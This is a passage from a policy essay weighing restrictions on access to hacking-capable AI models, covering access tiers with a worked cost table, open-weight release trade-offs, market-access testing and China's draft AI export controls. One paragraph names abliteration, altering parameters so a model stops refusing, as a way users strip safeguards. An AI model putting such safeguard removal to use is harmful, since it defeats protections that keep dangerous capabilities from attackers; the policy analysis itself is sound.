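A company that runs an online service can often install a software fix on all its computers within days. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve a fix, then find a time when no patient needs the machine. The organisations that most need protection may therefore gain the least from a short restriction, unless approved users and manufacturers deal with their equipment first.

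Restrictions also impose costs on legitimate users. The hypothetical model discussed earlier would add $50 million a year in expected losses from grid attacks if everyone could use it, and $10 million if only approved firms could, so restricting it avoids about $3.3 million in expected losses each month. Suppose the users who are shut out lose $2 million a month in useful work, and attackers can download an equivalent model after four months.

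| Length of restriction | Losses avoided | Cost to users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $13.3 million | $8 million | $5.3 million |
| 12 months | $13.3 million | $24 million | −$10.7 million |

A short lag therefore doesn't make a restriction pointless, because it limits the restriction's harms as well as its benefits. These figures also leave out the lasting value of repairs, and including it would make both restrictions look better. Keeping a restriction after attackers have an equivalent would be a mistake, so each access tier could have a review date, when a testing office would check whether any open-weight model could do the same job.

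The office would have to check more than a benchmark score, because two models might both finish a test attack in half their attempts, but one might need far more computing power or expert help. A model's size can also slow attackers down. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at one byte per parameter, so a user would need at least 25 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. A well-funded criminal group could rent those chips, but many amateurs would have to wait for a smaller model.

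Long reviews before release can use up some of the lead over open-weight models. If open-weight developers continue at the same pace and stay four months behind, a 30-day government review takes up a quarter of that time before approved defenders can start work. Officials could avoid this by letting a few defenders use the model during the review.

### The case for open-weight models

Open-weight developers can offer foreign customers a copy of the model that no government can switch off from abroad, which American companies with closed models can't do. A hospital can also run the model on its own computers, so patient records don't have to leave the building. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds that businesses get more control over costs and can adapt the model to their own work.

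Researchers can examine an open-weight model without asking the developer for permission, which matters given the disputes over evaluators' access to closed models. Small companies can build products on open-weight models they could not afford to train themselves. Governments in the G7 group of rich democracies have accepted some of these arguments. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that ministers linked openness to innovation, research and wider access. They also backed clearer definitions of "open" AI, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*.

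Openness can also help defenders more than attackers. If only a few approved companies can use a hacking model, thousands of other organizations must wait for them to find the flaws. With an open model, every hospital could start checking its own systems immediately. But this helps only hospitals with staff who can run the model and fix the flaws it finds, and an attacker needs just one flaw that a hospital has missed.

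The main difficulty with open-weight models is that a developer can't correct a mistake by recalling copies people have already downloaded, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, for example through abliteration, which alters the parameters that make the model refuse requests. The Paris signatories acknowledged this risk but said that efforts to address it should preserve the benefits of open-weight development.

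An open-weight release therefore needs a larger safety margin than a closed one at the same level of capability, though not necessarily a permanent ban. A developer could first offer the model as a monitored online service, share its findings with software companies, and publish the weights some months later if a testing office confirmed that those companies had fixed the most serious flaws. This would work better for hacking than for biological weapons, because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be patched like those in software.

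### Conditions on market access

A government can't directly order a foreign developer to delay a release, but it can require the developer to pass a test before serving domestic customers, as Hassabis wants the United States to do eventually.

This would give some open-weight developers a strong reason to submit their models for testing before publishing the parameters. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If US law barred Amazon from hosting models that had failed a review, Z.ai would lose the customers it reaches through Amazon.

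Market conditions work less well once the parameters are public. A bank would obey a ban, but a criminal would download the model from a server abroad, so the ban could deprive the bank of a useful defensive tool while doing almost nothing to stop the criminal. A developer that earned nothing in America could also ignore the condition. The policy is therefore most useful as a threat before release, and regulators would need a separate rule for defensive users if a dangerous model became available anyway.

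Foreign governments would also suspect protectionism if American companies wrote a test and Chinese models failed it. According to a column in Business Standard, governments have often used national security to justify trade barriers, though the new American and Chinese limits may reflect genuine concerns. Applying the same published threshold to domestic and foreign models would help, as would letting foreign testing institutes repeat the test.

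### China's draft export controls

In mid-2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report that Transpacifica discusses. On 16 October, the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI.

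Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export a large model's parameters, source code and other core technology if the model met any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) analyses them:

- **Training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations.** No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached this level by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
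- **At least two trillion parameters.** Four Chinese models qualified, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.
- **A place among the world's top ten.** Public rankings of performance, usage, safety or training efficiency could count, and the draft does not say whose rankings to use.

Outsiders can examine these conditions more easily than the NSA's classified threshold, but they are poor measures of danger. A developer could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters to stay under the second limit, and a model can rank in the top ten for usage because it is cheap. Some of the other controls are closer to capability thresholds. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a proposed ban on exporting AI tools that generate malicious code, meet technical thresholds and could attack critical systems. AI tools that help find software flaws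 would need a licence.

The Commerce Ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk thinks several of the controls, including those on frontier models, are mainly about protecting intellectual property. Both motives could be real, but officials worried about hackers would examine an open-weight release very carefully, while officials worried about copying might care more about a secret training method.

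The draft is lenient towards open models. The Straits Times reports that technology that is already public would be exempt, and that the ministry plans simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. According to Shivam, foreigners could also keep using certain Chinese models through websites and apps without receiving the parameters. If the ministry approved every open-weight export automatically, the controls would do little to keep dangerous models from foreign attackers.

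According to Akin, the proposal was still not final on 20 November, five days after comments closed. A temporary duty to register exports has applied since 16 October. The Chinese law firm JT&N explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the duty covers licensing model parameters to foreign users, and that registration is separate from the proposed export licence. Akin says it is still unsettled which activities companies must register. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which might include publishing a model for anyone to download.

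In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can close off its open models, but is not doing so now. Transpacifica wrote that Chinese labs provided practically all the up-to-date open-weight language models. If Beijing started refusing licences, attackers elsewhere might wait longer for an equivalent of the best American models, which would make American access tiers more effective. But a foreign hospital that had switched to a Chinese model after the June order would then depend on Beijing for its next upgrade.
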